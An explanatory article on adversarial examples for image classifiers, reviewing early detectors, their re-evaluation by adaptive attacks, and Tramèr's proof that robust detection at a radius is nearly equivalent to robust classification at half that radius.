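# Detecting adversarial examples and classifying them robustly: how far one task reduces to the other

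## Two defences against altered inputs, and why detection seemed the easier one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err. The usual setting is image classification, where a model assigns a picture a label such as "truck" or "ship". A person still sees a truck in the altered picture and usually notices no change, but the model returns "ship", often with high confidence. Researchers have worked on two defences: robust classifiers, which label the altered picture correctly, and detectors, which may reject a picture instead of labelling it. For years most of the field considered detection the more modest goal. Whether it is easier, and by how much, depends on how far a solution to one task can be used to solve the other.

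Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by changing the text of e-mails. The term "adversarial example" came later, around 2014, with work on deep neural networks. People were surprised that these networks could fail after a change too small to see, whereas a spammer in the older studies might rewrite a whole message. Altered inputs also transfer, meaning that a picture that fools one model often fools another with a different design and training, so an attacker may not need access to the target.

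### Distance and radius

To make "slightly" precise, researchers choose a distance between pictures and set an upper limit on it, called the radius and written ε. Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the picture, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit may change every pixel, but each only a little. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets the attacker choose between a few large changes and many small ones.

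CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on the original scale, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. If the attacker uses the full allowance on all 3,072 values, the ℓ2 distance is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1, but an ℓ∞ distance almost 32 times the allowance. Readers therefore need to know both the metric and the data set to interpret a radius. MNIST, with 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, and ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, also recur in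 this literature.

### What counts as success

The definitions that make the two tasks comparable come from Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Natural pictures x and their true labels y follow some distribution D. A classifier is a function f that assigns one of the available labels to every possible picture. A detector is a classifier with one more possible output, ⊥, which stands for rejection. The risk of either is its ordinary error rate on natural pictures:

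$$R(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x)\neq y\,\big]$$

For a classifier, the robust risk at radius ε is the share of natural pictures around which at least one point within the radius gets a wrong label. With d for the chosen distance and x̂ for the altered picture,

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(\hat x)\neq y\ \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\leq\epsilon\,\big]$$

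A detector gets more room. It fails on a natural picture if it does not label that picture correctly, or if some altered version within the radius receives a wrong label. A rejected altered version does no harm:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\leq\epsilon\,\big]$$

This last quantity is the robust risk with detection. A classifier's robust accuracy is 1 minus its robust risk, and a detector's robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus its robust risk with detection.

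For a photograph of a truck, a robust classifier must answer "truck" at every point within the radius. A robust detector must answer "truck" on the photograph itself, but at every other point within the radius it may answer either "truck" or ⊥. The definition counts ⊥ on the untouched photograph as an error because otherwise a useless program that rejects every picture would have a robust risk of zero.

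A classifier is a detector that never outputs ⊥, and by these formulas the two robust risks are equal for such a detector. A robust classifier at radius 8/255 is therefore also a robust detector at 8/255, so detection is no harder than classification at the same radius.

Papers on detectors more often report a different pair of numbers. The false-positive rate is the share of natural inputs that the detector rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that it lets through. Most detectors compute a score and reject inputs on one side of a threshold, so a stricter threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never rejects a natural picture, but useless if it catches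 attacks by rejecting many natural pictures. They ask researchers to report at least the share of adversarial examples caught when the detector rejects 1% of natural inputs.

These rates also differ from the quantities in the formulas. The robust risk refers to the worst point within the radius, but a researcher measures the false-negative rate on the adversarial examples that the chosen attack produced, which may not include that point. The design of the attack therefore matters a great deal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works. A static attack targets the bare model and ignores the defence, so its failure shows little about what a better-informed attacker could do.

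Only a certified defence avoids this dependence on attacks, because it comes with a mathematical proof that no alteration of a given input within the radius changes the output. All other defences are empirical, and the strongest of them is adversarial training. The trainer attacks the model during training and adds the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) says that this at least doubles the training effort and that the trainer can include only attacks they know. Even so, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still lists adversarial training as a success against a range of attacks, and Tramèr calls it the only empirical defence to have stood the test of time.

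### The case for detection

Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and that researchers had turned to detection because of this difficulty. This was reasonable because, under the definitions, a detector has strictly more acceptable answers than a classifier, and it does not have to identify what an altered picture originally showed.

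Detection also seemed easier because adversarial examples are made differently from natural photographs. They come from an optimisation procedure that adjusts pixel values to make the network give a wrong answer. This procedure seemed likely to leave a statistical trace that people couldn't see but that a test on pixel values or on the network's internal activity could pick up. A detector would then only have to find that trace.

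Rejection also has practical uses. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base when it meets a suspicious input. An operator who runs a classifier as an online service could identify the clients who send such inputs and block them. Another of their examples is malware detection, where an attacker can try many variants and needs only one to get through. Even a strong classifier eventually loses to such an attacker, but an operator who notices the failed attempts can intervene before one succeeds. Rejection doesn't help where the system must act on every input. An attacker who only wants to stop a service from working may also be satisfied with rejections, even though the formal definition counts them as a success for the defence.

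Detectors also took little work to deploy. Many run alongside the existing model and leave it unchanged, so an owner can add one without retraining the model or changing the labels it gives to images the detector accepts.

### How the early detectors worked

Xu and colleagues grouped the detection methods proposed at the time by the evidence they use: disagreement between several predictions for the same input, statistics of the input or of the network's internal activity, or the output of a trained detector.

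Their own method, feature squeezing, runs the model on the picture and again on a simplified copy, and rejects the picture if the two sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold. One way to simplify the picture is to reduce the number of colour levels. With 4 bits per colour channel instead of 8, only sixteen levels remain, 17 steps apart on the original scale. A colour value of 119 is one of these levels, so rounding removes any shift of up to 8 steps from it. But a value of 125 rounds to 119, and if the attacker first moves it to 133, it rounds to 136 instead. The other way is to smooth the picture, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated large changes.

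In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Xu and colleagues, classifying pictures after smoothing them with a 2 × 2 window raised the share of attacked pictures labelled correctly from about 2% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on natural pictures from 94.8% to 89.3%. Comparing the predictions for the original and smoothed pictures uses the same effect without having to label every natural picture from its smoothed version. These attacks were static, however. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the method as powerful against static attackers, and Xu and colleagues left its strength against adaptive attackers for further study.

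Other detectors measure how typical a picture's features are. Each layer of a neural network turns the picture into a new list of numbers, its features, and later layers respond more to content than to single pixels. Feinman and colleagues proposed one such detector in 2017, which Carlini and Wagner re-examined. It compares the picture's features in the last hidden layer with those of all training pictures that have the predicted label. If few of those pictures have similar features, the new picture's estimated density is low and the detector rejects it.

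A variant replaces the neighbours with a summary of each class. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, to the features of every class at every layer. For a new picture with features f(x), they find the class whose mean μ is nearest in the squared Mahalanobis distance

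$$(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how far the features normally spread in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where natural pictures hardly vary. The method then adds a small change to the picture, computes a score at each layer, and combines the scores with a simple trained rule. The Gaussian assumption is not absurd. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that classification by the nearest Gaussian does about as well as the network's usual output layer, or better. But such a result concerns natural pictures, and it leaves open whether an attacker can steer an altered picture close to the mean of the wrong class.

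A more direct approach is to train the detector on examples of attacks. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to the inner layers of an image classifier and trained it to tell genuine pictures from altered ones. They left the classifier unchanged, so it remained as accurate on natural pictures. The small network caught attacks similar to or weaker than those in its training data. Metzen and colleagues also demonstrated an attack on both networks at once and proposed a training procedure against it. In the same year, Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an additional class for adversarial examples.

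### The re-evaluations of 2017 and 2020

Carlini and Wagner attacked all ten methods from the first seven papers on detection, varying what the attacker knew. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector but used a stronger attack than the original papers had. Metzen's detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of natural pictures.

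An attacker with full knowledge of the detector defeated all ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner measured the remaining protection by the average ℓ2 distance that a successful attack needs. The table gives their results for five of the detectors, including a second method by Feinman and colleagues. This method repeats the prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off and rejects the image if the predictions vary.

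| Detector | Pictures | Share caught when the attacker is unaware of the detector | Average ℓ2 distance an informed attacker needs, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05, then 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05, then 2.31 |
| Small network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, at 28% false positives | 0.169, then 0.227 |
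| Density among training features | MNIST | effective, no rate reported | 2.05, then 3.81 |
| Variation under random switching-off | MNIST | 75% | 2.05, then 3.68 |
| Variation under random switching-off | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about five times larger, 1.1 |

The detectors that rely on a second network do best in the third column and worst in the fourth. They caught nearly every attack by an opponent unaware of them, but an informed opponent could evade them by increasing the distance from the original image by about 10%. The random method held up best in the study, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one not completely broken. Even so, the altered CIFAR-10 pictures that evaded it were still indistinguishable from the originals by eye.

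One detector looked for the supposed statistical trace using principal component analysis, which describes pictures along the directions in which they vary most. It found that adversarial digits put unusual weight on the last and least important directions. The difference was real on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border of the images, where natural digits are almost always black and altered ones are not quite black. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. The density method, also tested on CIFAR-10, scored the adversarial example as more typical than the natural picture it came from in 80% of cases. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary pictures.

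Seven of the ten methods came without public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them, and they found Metzen's detector hard to train. A better version might have caught more of the attacks made without knowledge of it. It is less likely that better training would have stopped attackers who knew about the detectors, who succeeded every time against the two other neural-network detectors with alterations barely larger than before. Feature squeezing was not among the ten, but He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and found it ineffective against an adaptive attacker.

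Testing standards then appeared to improve. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published guidelines for testing defences and remarked that most papers proposing one are "quickly shown to be incorrect". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of new defences whose own papers tested them against an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether the better testing had produced better defences.

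Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors, and circumvented them all. A detector called "The Odds are Odd" checks whether adding random noise to a picture changes the model's scores. Its paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that rate to 0% while fooling the classifier every time, so the detector rejected natural pictures more often than adversarial ones. Another detector combined the noise test with a measure of how many steps an attack needs to change the label. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and again nothing was detected.

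The pattern also held for speech recognition. One detector compared the transcript of part of a recording with the corresponding part of the full transcript, on the assumption that the two would be inconsistent if the recording was adversarial. The informed attack always produced the chosen transcript and passed the test. The median change it needed rose from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

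One defence partly withstood attack. It used a separate detector for each class and trained these detectors adversarially, a technique borrowed from robust classification. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that it would resist their attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from the reported 30% to 11% for the version with an ordinary classifier in front, and from 55% to 37% for the version that classified by the detectors' own scores. The 37% is respectable, but plain adversarial training achieves more without any reject option.

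A successful attack is conclusive evidence against the defence it breaks. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and the twelve groups that replied all confirmed the findings. But such attacks cannot show that detection in general is hopeless, and Tramèr and colleagues expressly do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. Each re-evaluation dealt with particular detectors, one at a time, and took considerable skill. Standard automated attacks could not reduce this work much, because tools such as AutoAttack, a fixed battery of strong attacks for classifiers, do not apply directly to models that can reject an input.

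Readers therefore had trouble judging new detection results. Tramèr illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ distance. One is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255, and the other is that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Readers would immediately suspect the first claim, because the best result from adversarial training without additional data was about 79%. They had no trusted figure to compare with the second. Its radius is twice as large, which makes it sound bold, but people believed detection was easier, which makes it sound plausible. Short of breaking the detector, readers could not tell which impression was right until Tramèr proved that a robust detector at one radius yields an equally robust, though impractically slow, classifier at half that radius.

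## The 2021–2022 proof that a detector yields a classifier at half the radius

Tramèr presented the result at a workshop in 2021 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. Theorem 4 converts a detector robust at radius ε into a classifier robust at ε/2, and Theorem 5 does the reverse. Computer scientists call such a conversion a reduction because it reduces the problem of building one thing to the problem of building another. Both proofs use only the original model's outputs, so the model can be a neural network, a statistical test or any other program.

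### From a detector to a classifier

Theorem 4 starts from a detector f with risk α on natural pictures and robust risk with detection β at radius ε. The distance d may be any metric, which means that it is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. The theorem then gives a classifier g with

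$$R(g)\leq\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(g)\leq\beta$$

For example, take a detector that labels 95% of natural pictures correctly and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. It yields a classifier that labels at least 95% of natural pictures correctly and has at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255.

The forward construction tells us exactly what g does with an input z, whether or not someone has altered it:

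1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, return the same label.
2. If it rejects z, search all points within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts. If there is such a point, return the label that the detector gives it.
3. If there is no such point, guess a label at random.

The search may stop at any accepted point, even if it is neither the closest one nor the original picture, because g only has to recover the label. For photographs, nobody could finish the search in a reasonable time, but g is still a well-defined function with a robust risk.

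The bound on natural pictures holds because g repeats f's label whenever f accepts a picture, so g is right wherever f is right. g may do better than f, because every natural picture that f rejects counts as an error for f, and g may label some of these correctly.

For the robust bound, take a natural picture x with true label y, and suppose that g fails on it at radius ε/2. Then there is an altered picture x̂ within ε/2 of x that g labels wrongly. This can happen in three ways, and in each of them f fails on the same picture x at radius ε:

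- The detector accepts x̂ and gives it a wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε/2 of x, it is also within ε, so f fails on x.
- The detector rejects x̂, and the search returns a point x′ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x')\leq d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\leq \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

 so x′ is itself an altered version of x within the radius ε, and f gives it a wrong label.
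- The detector rejects x̂, and the search finds no accepted point, so g guesses. But x is within ε/2 of x̂, so the search covered x as well. The detector must therefore reject x, and the definition counts the rejection of a natural picture as an error.

So g can fail at ε/2 only on pictures where f fails at ε. These make up a share β of all natural pictures, which proves the theorem.

The bounds would still hold if the classifier always answered "truck" in step 3 instead of guessing at random, because the proof counts every guess as a failure. They do depend on the rule that rejecting a natural picture is an error, since a detector that rejects everything yields a classifier that guesses every time.

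They also depend on β covering the worst case, because the search may return any accepted point near x̂, including one that no known attack would produce.

### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers and only two occur naturally, 0 in class A and 10 in class B. A detector labels every number within 1 of 0 as A and every number within 1 of 10 as B, and it rejects the rest. The closest number to 0 that it labels B is 9, and the closest number to 10 that it labels A is 1, so the detector is perfectly robust at every radius below 9. This example uses ε = 8.8.

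Theorem 4 gives a classifier for attackers who can move an input by up to 4.4. Such an attacker can move 0 to 4.4, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8.8. The only accepted numbers in this interval lie between 0 and 1 and are all labeled A, so the classifier correctly answers A. The table shows the results for this input and three others.

| Input | Detector's output | Interval searched | Accepted numbers in the interval | Classifier's output |
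|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | no search needed | | A |
| 4.4 | ⊥ | 0 to 8.8 | 0 to 1, label A | A |
| 5 | ⊥ | 0.6 to 9.4 | 0.6 to 1, label A; 9 to 9.4, label B | A or B |
| 5.6 | ⊥ | 1.2 to 10 | 9 to 10, label B | B |

The answer at 5 depends on which accepted number the search finds. This does not contradict the theorem, because 5 is more than 4.4 away from both natural inputs.

Now suppose the detector's designer had claimed a radius of 9.4. An attacker of the classifier could then move 0 to 4.7, the search would run from 0 to 9.4, and it might return 9.2 with the label B. The classifier would be wrong, but its search would have found an input on which the detector also fails, because 9.2 is within 9.4 of 0 and the detector labels it B. The designer's claim was therefore false.

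### Why half the radius is the best possible

A small change to the example shows that no construction can guarantee more than half of the radius. Suppose the detector accepts 0 and 10 and rejects every other number. An attacker who starts at 0 has to move a distance of 10 to obtain the label B, so the detector is perfectly robust at every radius below 10.

A classifier must label the number 5. If it answers A, an attacker can cause an error by moving 10 to 5, and if it answers B, an attacker can cause one by moving 0 to 5. Every classifier therefore fails on at least one of the two natural inputs at radius 5. If both inputs are equally common, its robust risk is at least 1/2.

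Suppose a theorem turned every detector robust at ε into a classifier robust at 0.51ε. With ε = 9.9, the detector still has zero robust risk, but the classifier would have to be robust at 5.049, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any factor above 1/2, because we can choose ε close enough to 10 that the classifier's radius exceeds 5.

This limits what a detector's robustness implies by itself, but a particular data set may allow a more robust classifier. If the natural inputs were 0 and 100 instead, a classifier could be robust at any radius below 50. A detector for the same inputs could still be robust only at 8.8, which would imply only that a classifier robust at 4.4 exists.

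### The same relation in error-correcting codes

Researchers who study error-correcting codes have long known a similar relation between detecting and correcting errors. Tramèr compares his construction to minimum-distance decoding, a method from coding theory, and credits Alex Ozdemir with suggesting the connection.

The simplest example is a repetition code, which sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Noise may flip some of the bits in these two codewords on the way. The Hamming distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ, so the codewords have a distance of 3.

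A receiver who only wants to detect errors accepts the two codewords and rejects the other six possible words. This works as long as noise flips at most two bits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. A receiver who wants to correct errors instead chooses the codeword closest to the word that arrived, which is called minimum-distance decoding. If 010 arrives, the receiver reads it as 000, which is one flip away, rather than 111, which is two. But if noise flips two bits of 000 and 110 arrives, the receiver wrongly chooses 111. The code therefore detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In general, if any two codewords differ in at least m positions, the code detects up to m − 1 errors and corrects up to half as many, rounded down.

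The codewords correspond to the natural inputs, the receiver who rejects to the detector, and the Hamming distance to the metric, with ε = 2. When 010 arrives, the forward construction searches all words within distance 1, which are 010, 110, 000 and 011. The detector accepts only 000, so the construction returns the label of 000.

Images differ from codes in two respects. An engineer can choose codewords that are far apart, but nobody chooses which photographs occur naturally or has a complete list of them. The set of pictures that the detector accepts takes the place of this list. The classifier's task is also easier than the receiver's, because the receiver must recover the exact message, while the classifier can use any accepted picture of a truck to conclude that the altered picture shows a truck.

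### From a classifier back to a detector

Theorem 5 starts from a classifier g with robust risk β at radius ε/2. It gives a detector f with

$$R(f)\leq\beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)\leq\beta$$

The reverse construction also relies on a search:

1. Run the classifier on the input z and note its label.
2. Search all points within ε/2 of z for one to which the classifier gives a different label.
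3. If there is such a point, reject z. Otherwise return the label from step 1.

The detector thus rejects every input close to a border between two classes. In the example on the line, a classifier might answer A for every number below 5 and B for all others. This classifier is robust at 4.4. The detector built from it labels numbers below 0.6 A, labels numbers from 9.4 up B, and rejects everything in between, including 0.6 itself. An attacker who can move an input by 8.8 can move 0 only as far as 8.8, which the detector still rejects.

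The proof shows that if f fails at radius ε on a natural picture x with label y, then g fails on x at ε/2. Suppose first that f does not label x itself correctly. If g were robust on x, it would answer y at every point within ε/2, so the search would find no other label and f would answer y. So g is not robust on x.

Suppose instead that f accepts an altered picture x̂ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label ŷ. Since f accepts x̂, the classifier g must label every point within ε/2 of x̂ as ŷ. The point x\* halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so g labels it ŷ and is therefore wrong at a point within ε/2 of the natural picture x.

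Unlike the forward conversion, this one lowers accuracy on natural pictures. The detector labels a natural picture correctly only if the classifier is right at every point within ε/2 of it. Its accuracy on natural pictures therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy, which may be much lower than the classifier's own accuracy on natural pictures.

Published figures suggest how much accuracy on natural pictures the reverse construction loses. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a classifier adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, with 86.54% accuracy on natural pictures and 57.79% robust accuracy. If we take these numbers at face value, the construction gives a detector at 8/255 with 57.79% robust accuracy with detection. But the detector labels only 57.79% of natural pictures correctly, because it rejects almost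 29% of all natural pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. A classifier that Tsipras and colleagues trained directly at 8/255 reached 79.57% on natural pictures and 41.93% robust accuracy. Compared with that classifier, the detector would be about 16 percentage points more accurate under attack but about 22 points less accurate on natural pictures. The robust accuracies were measured with attacks rather than proved, so the true values may be lower.

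A certified classifier can replace the search with its own proof that the label is constant around an input. Tramèr notes that this is efficient but only approximates the construction, because the classifier may fail to certify an input on which it is robust. The detector then rejects more inputs than necessary.

### How the price of rejection changes the factor

The definition of a robust detector lets it reject even a barely altered picture without penalty. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejections are often burdensome. For example, a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in. They therefore count a rejection as an error if the alteration is no larger than a fraction *a* of the radius ε, and they allow the width of the detector's rejection zone to vary.

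Their theorem is for two classes. Suppose that a detector rejects every input within mε of a classifier's border and otherwise repeats the classifier's label. The detector's robust risk, with the additional errors, is then no larger than the classifier's robust risk at the radius

$$\epsilon'=\max\{(a+m)\,\epsilon,\ (1-m)\,\epsilon\}$$

The term with a + m accounts for rejections that count as errors, and the term with 1 − m accounts for wrong labels beyond the zone. As the zone widens, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The bound is best when the two are equal.

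If rejection counts as an error only for unaltered pictures, then a = 0, and the best choice, m = 1/2, gives ε′ = ε/2, which is Theorem 5. If the detector must also accept pictures altered by up to half the radius, the best choice is m = 1/4, and the classifier has to be robust at 3ε/4. For a detector at 8/255, this means a classifier at 6/255 instead of 4/255. If every rejection within the radius counts as an error, then a = 1 and ε′ = ε, so the reject option brings no benefit. The factor of 2 depends on the detector being free to reject slightly altered pictures.

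The proof of Theorem 5 also needs g to be right at every point within ε/2 of the natural picture, since the halfway point could be any of them. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) adapts the construction to learners that see the unlabelled test inputs before they fix their predictions. This condition does not hold there, because the learner's robustness is guaranteed only around one point, a third of the way from the natural picture to the altered one. The adapted detector therefore checks for a constant label within ε/3 instead of ε/2. If the label is constant within ε/3 of both that point and the altered picture, the two regions meet two thirds of the way along, so both have the same label.

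### What the two theorems give together

For the usual image distances, the two theorems can be combined into one equation:

$$\inf_{f}R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=\inf_{g}R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(g)$$

Here f ranges over all detectors and g over all classifiers, however slow, and "inf" stands for the lowest value they can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. Theorem 4 shows that the right side is no larger than the left, and Theorem 5 shows that the left is no larger than the right. In this sense, the reject option exactly doubles the achievable radius. Tramèr concludes that robust detection and robust classification are nearly equivalent problems if one ignores how much computation they require.

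The equation concerns the best models that exist in principle, whether or not anyone can find or run them. It does not show that robust detection is impossible, since good detectors exist at 8/255 if good classifiers exist at 4/255. It also does not cover accuracy on natural pictures, which can fall when one converts a detector into a classifier and back. For example, if the original detector has a risk of 5% on natural pictures and a robust risk of 10%, Theorem 5 guarantees only that the new detector's risk on natural pictures is at most 10%.

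### Which distances the proofs allow

Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric. Theorem 4 does hold for any metric, because its proof uses only the triangle inequality and the symmetry of distance. The proof of Theorem 5 also requires that whenever two points are at most ε apart, some point lies within ε/2 of both. For ℓ2, ℓ∞ and any other distance that comes from a norm, the average (x + x̂)/2 is such a point. Chen and colleagues assume a distance of this kind and choose their intermediate point on the line between the two pictures.

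Other metrics may have no such point. In the discrete metric, any two different points are at distance 1. With ε = 1, no other picture lies within ε/2 of a given picture, so a classifier that labels all natural pictures correctly has zero robust risk at ε/2. Theorem 5 would then give a perfect detector at radius 1. But at radius 1 an attacker may replace a picture of a truck with any other picture, including a natural picture of a ship. No detector can withstand this. If it accepts pictures under both labels, the attacker can always switch to one with the wrong label, and if it uses only one label, it is wrong on every natural picture of the other class. Theorem 5 is therefore false for this metric.

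The repetition code gives a less artificial counterexample. Its receiver corrects one flipped bit, and because distances between words are whole numbers, it is also robust at distance 1.5. Theorem 5 would then imply that some receiver can detect three flipped bits. But three flips turn 000 into 111, which every useful receiver must accept. The proof fails because no word is within 1.5 of both codewords. The theorem holds for ε = 2, because any two words that differ in two positions have a word between them that differs from each in one position.

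The same problem occurs in image files, where colour values are whole numbers. If the attacker may change each value by only 1 step, half the radius allows no change, so a classifier's robustness at that radius is just its ordinary accuracy. The problem does not arise when the attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps, because some valid picture is always within 4 steps of both the original and the altered one. Tramèr's definitions avoid it by letting colour values be any real number. The error in Theorem 5's statement therefore has little effect on the published comparisons between detectors and classifiers, which use the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances.

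Neither theorem covers adversarial patches, where the attacker may change the pixels in one connected region as much as they like, for example by placing a sticker on a road sign. Researchers usually measure a patch by its number of pixels, and Tramèr points out that this measure violates the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker changes a 5 × 5 square in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 picture, and the search then changes a 5 × 5 square in the bottom right corner. Each patch has 25 pixels, but a single square that covers both must cover all 1,024 pixels of the picture. A detector that withstands any one patch of 50 pixels may therefore still mislabel the picture that the search finds, so the proof of Theorem 4 fails.

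One could instead count all changed pixels, wherever they are. This count is a metric, so Theorem 4 applies to it. But a detector would then have to withstand 50 changed pixels scattered over the whole picture, which is much more than patch detectors are designed for. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar reduction exists for patches.

### Limits on classifiers that also bind detectors

Theorem 4 also extends impossibility results from classifiers to detectors. Suppose no classifier with a given accuracy on natural inputs can exceed some robust accuracy at radius r. Then no detector with the same accuracy on natural inputs can exceed that robust accuracy at radius 2r, because the forward construction would turn it into a classifier that breaks the limit. This argument requires the limit to cover slow classifiers too, because the construction produces one.

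The best-known relevant limit comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who describe a classification task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class with probability p, say 95%. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η in class +1 and −η in class −1. Because η is small, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all of them predicts it with more than 99% accuracy once η is at least 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 is enough.

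An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η, or 0.06 in this example, can shift every weak feature from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on natural inputs then has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 95%, this equals 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%.

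The proof compares attacked inputs with natural ones. Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on natural inputs whose strong feature matches the class, and e₂ its error rate on those whose strong feature is misleading. Its total error is p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂, which is at most δ. Now take an input of class +1 with a matching strong feature and shift its weak features. It then looks exactly like a natural input of class −1 with a misleading strong feature. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so it labels the attacked input correctly only as often as it labels the natural one wrongly, which is e₂. For inputs with a misleading strong feature, the corresponding figure is e₁. Since p is at least 1/2, the accuracy under this attack is

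$$p\,e_2+(1-p)\,e_1\ \leq\ \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,e_2+p\,e_1\big]\ \leq\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

This argument holds however long the classifier takes to run, so the limit also applies to detectors. By Theorem 4, a detector with 99% accuracy on natural inputs has at most 19% robust accuracy with detection at a radius of 4η.

Applying the proof of Tsipras and colleagues directly to a detector gives a stronger limit for this task. The attacked inputs look like natural inputs of the other class, which an accurate detector has to accept and label as that class. It therefore also accepts the attacked inputs and labels them wrongly. If e₁ and e₂ include rejections, the calculation stays the same, and the 19% limit already applies at a radius of 2η. Transferring the limit through Theorem 4 requires no new proof but may give a weaker limit than necessary.

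The example also shows that no construction can always avoid the loss of accuracy in Theorem 5. A classifier that uses only the average of the weak features has more than 99% accuracy on natural inputs. Its robust accuracy at radius η is 50%, because the attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature to zero. If one could always convert a classifier into a detector at twice the radius without losing accuracy on natural inputs, there would be a detector with 99% accuracy on natural inputs and 50% robust accuracy with detection at 2η, but a detector with that natural accuracy can reach at most 19%.

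This applies to photographs only if they resemble the artificial task. Tsipras and colleagues present their example as a possible explanation for the lower accuracy of adversarially trained image classifiers. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues instead that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. If the standard data sets are representative, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust. By Theorem 5, an accurate detector robust at twice the radius would then also exist, so the limit from the artificial task would not constrain detectors for photographs.

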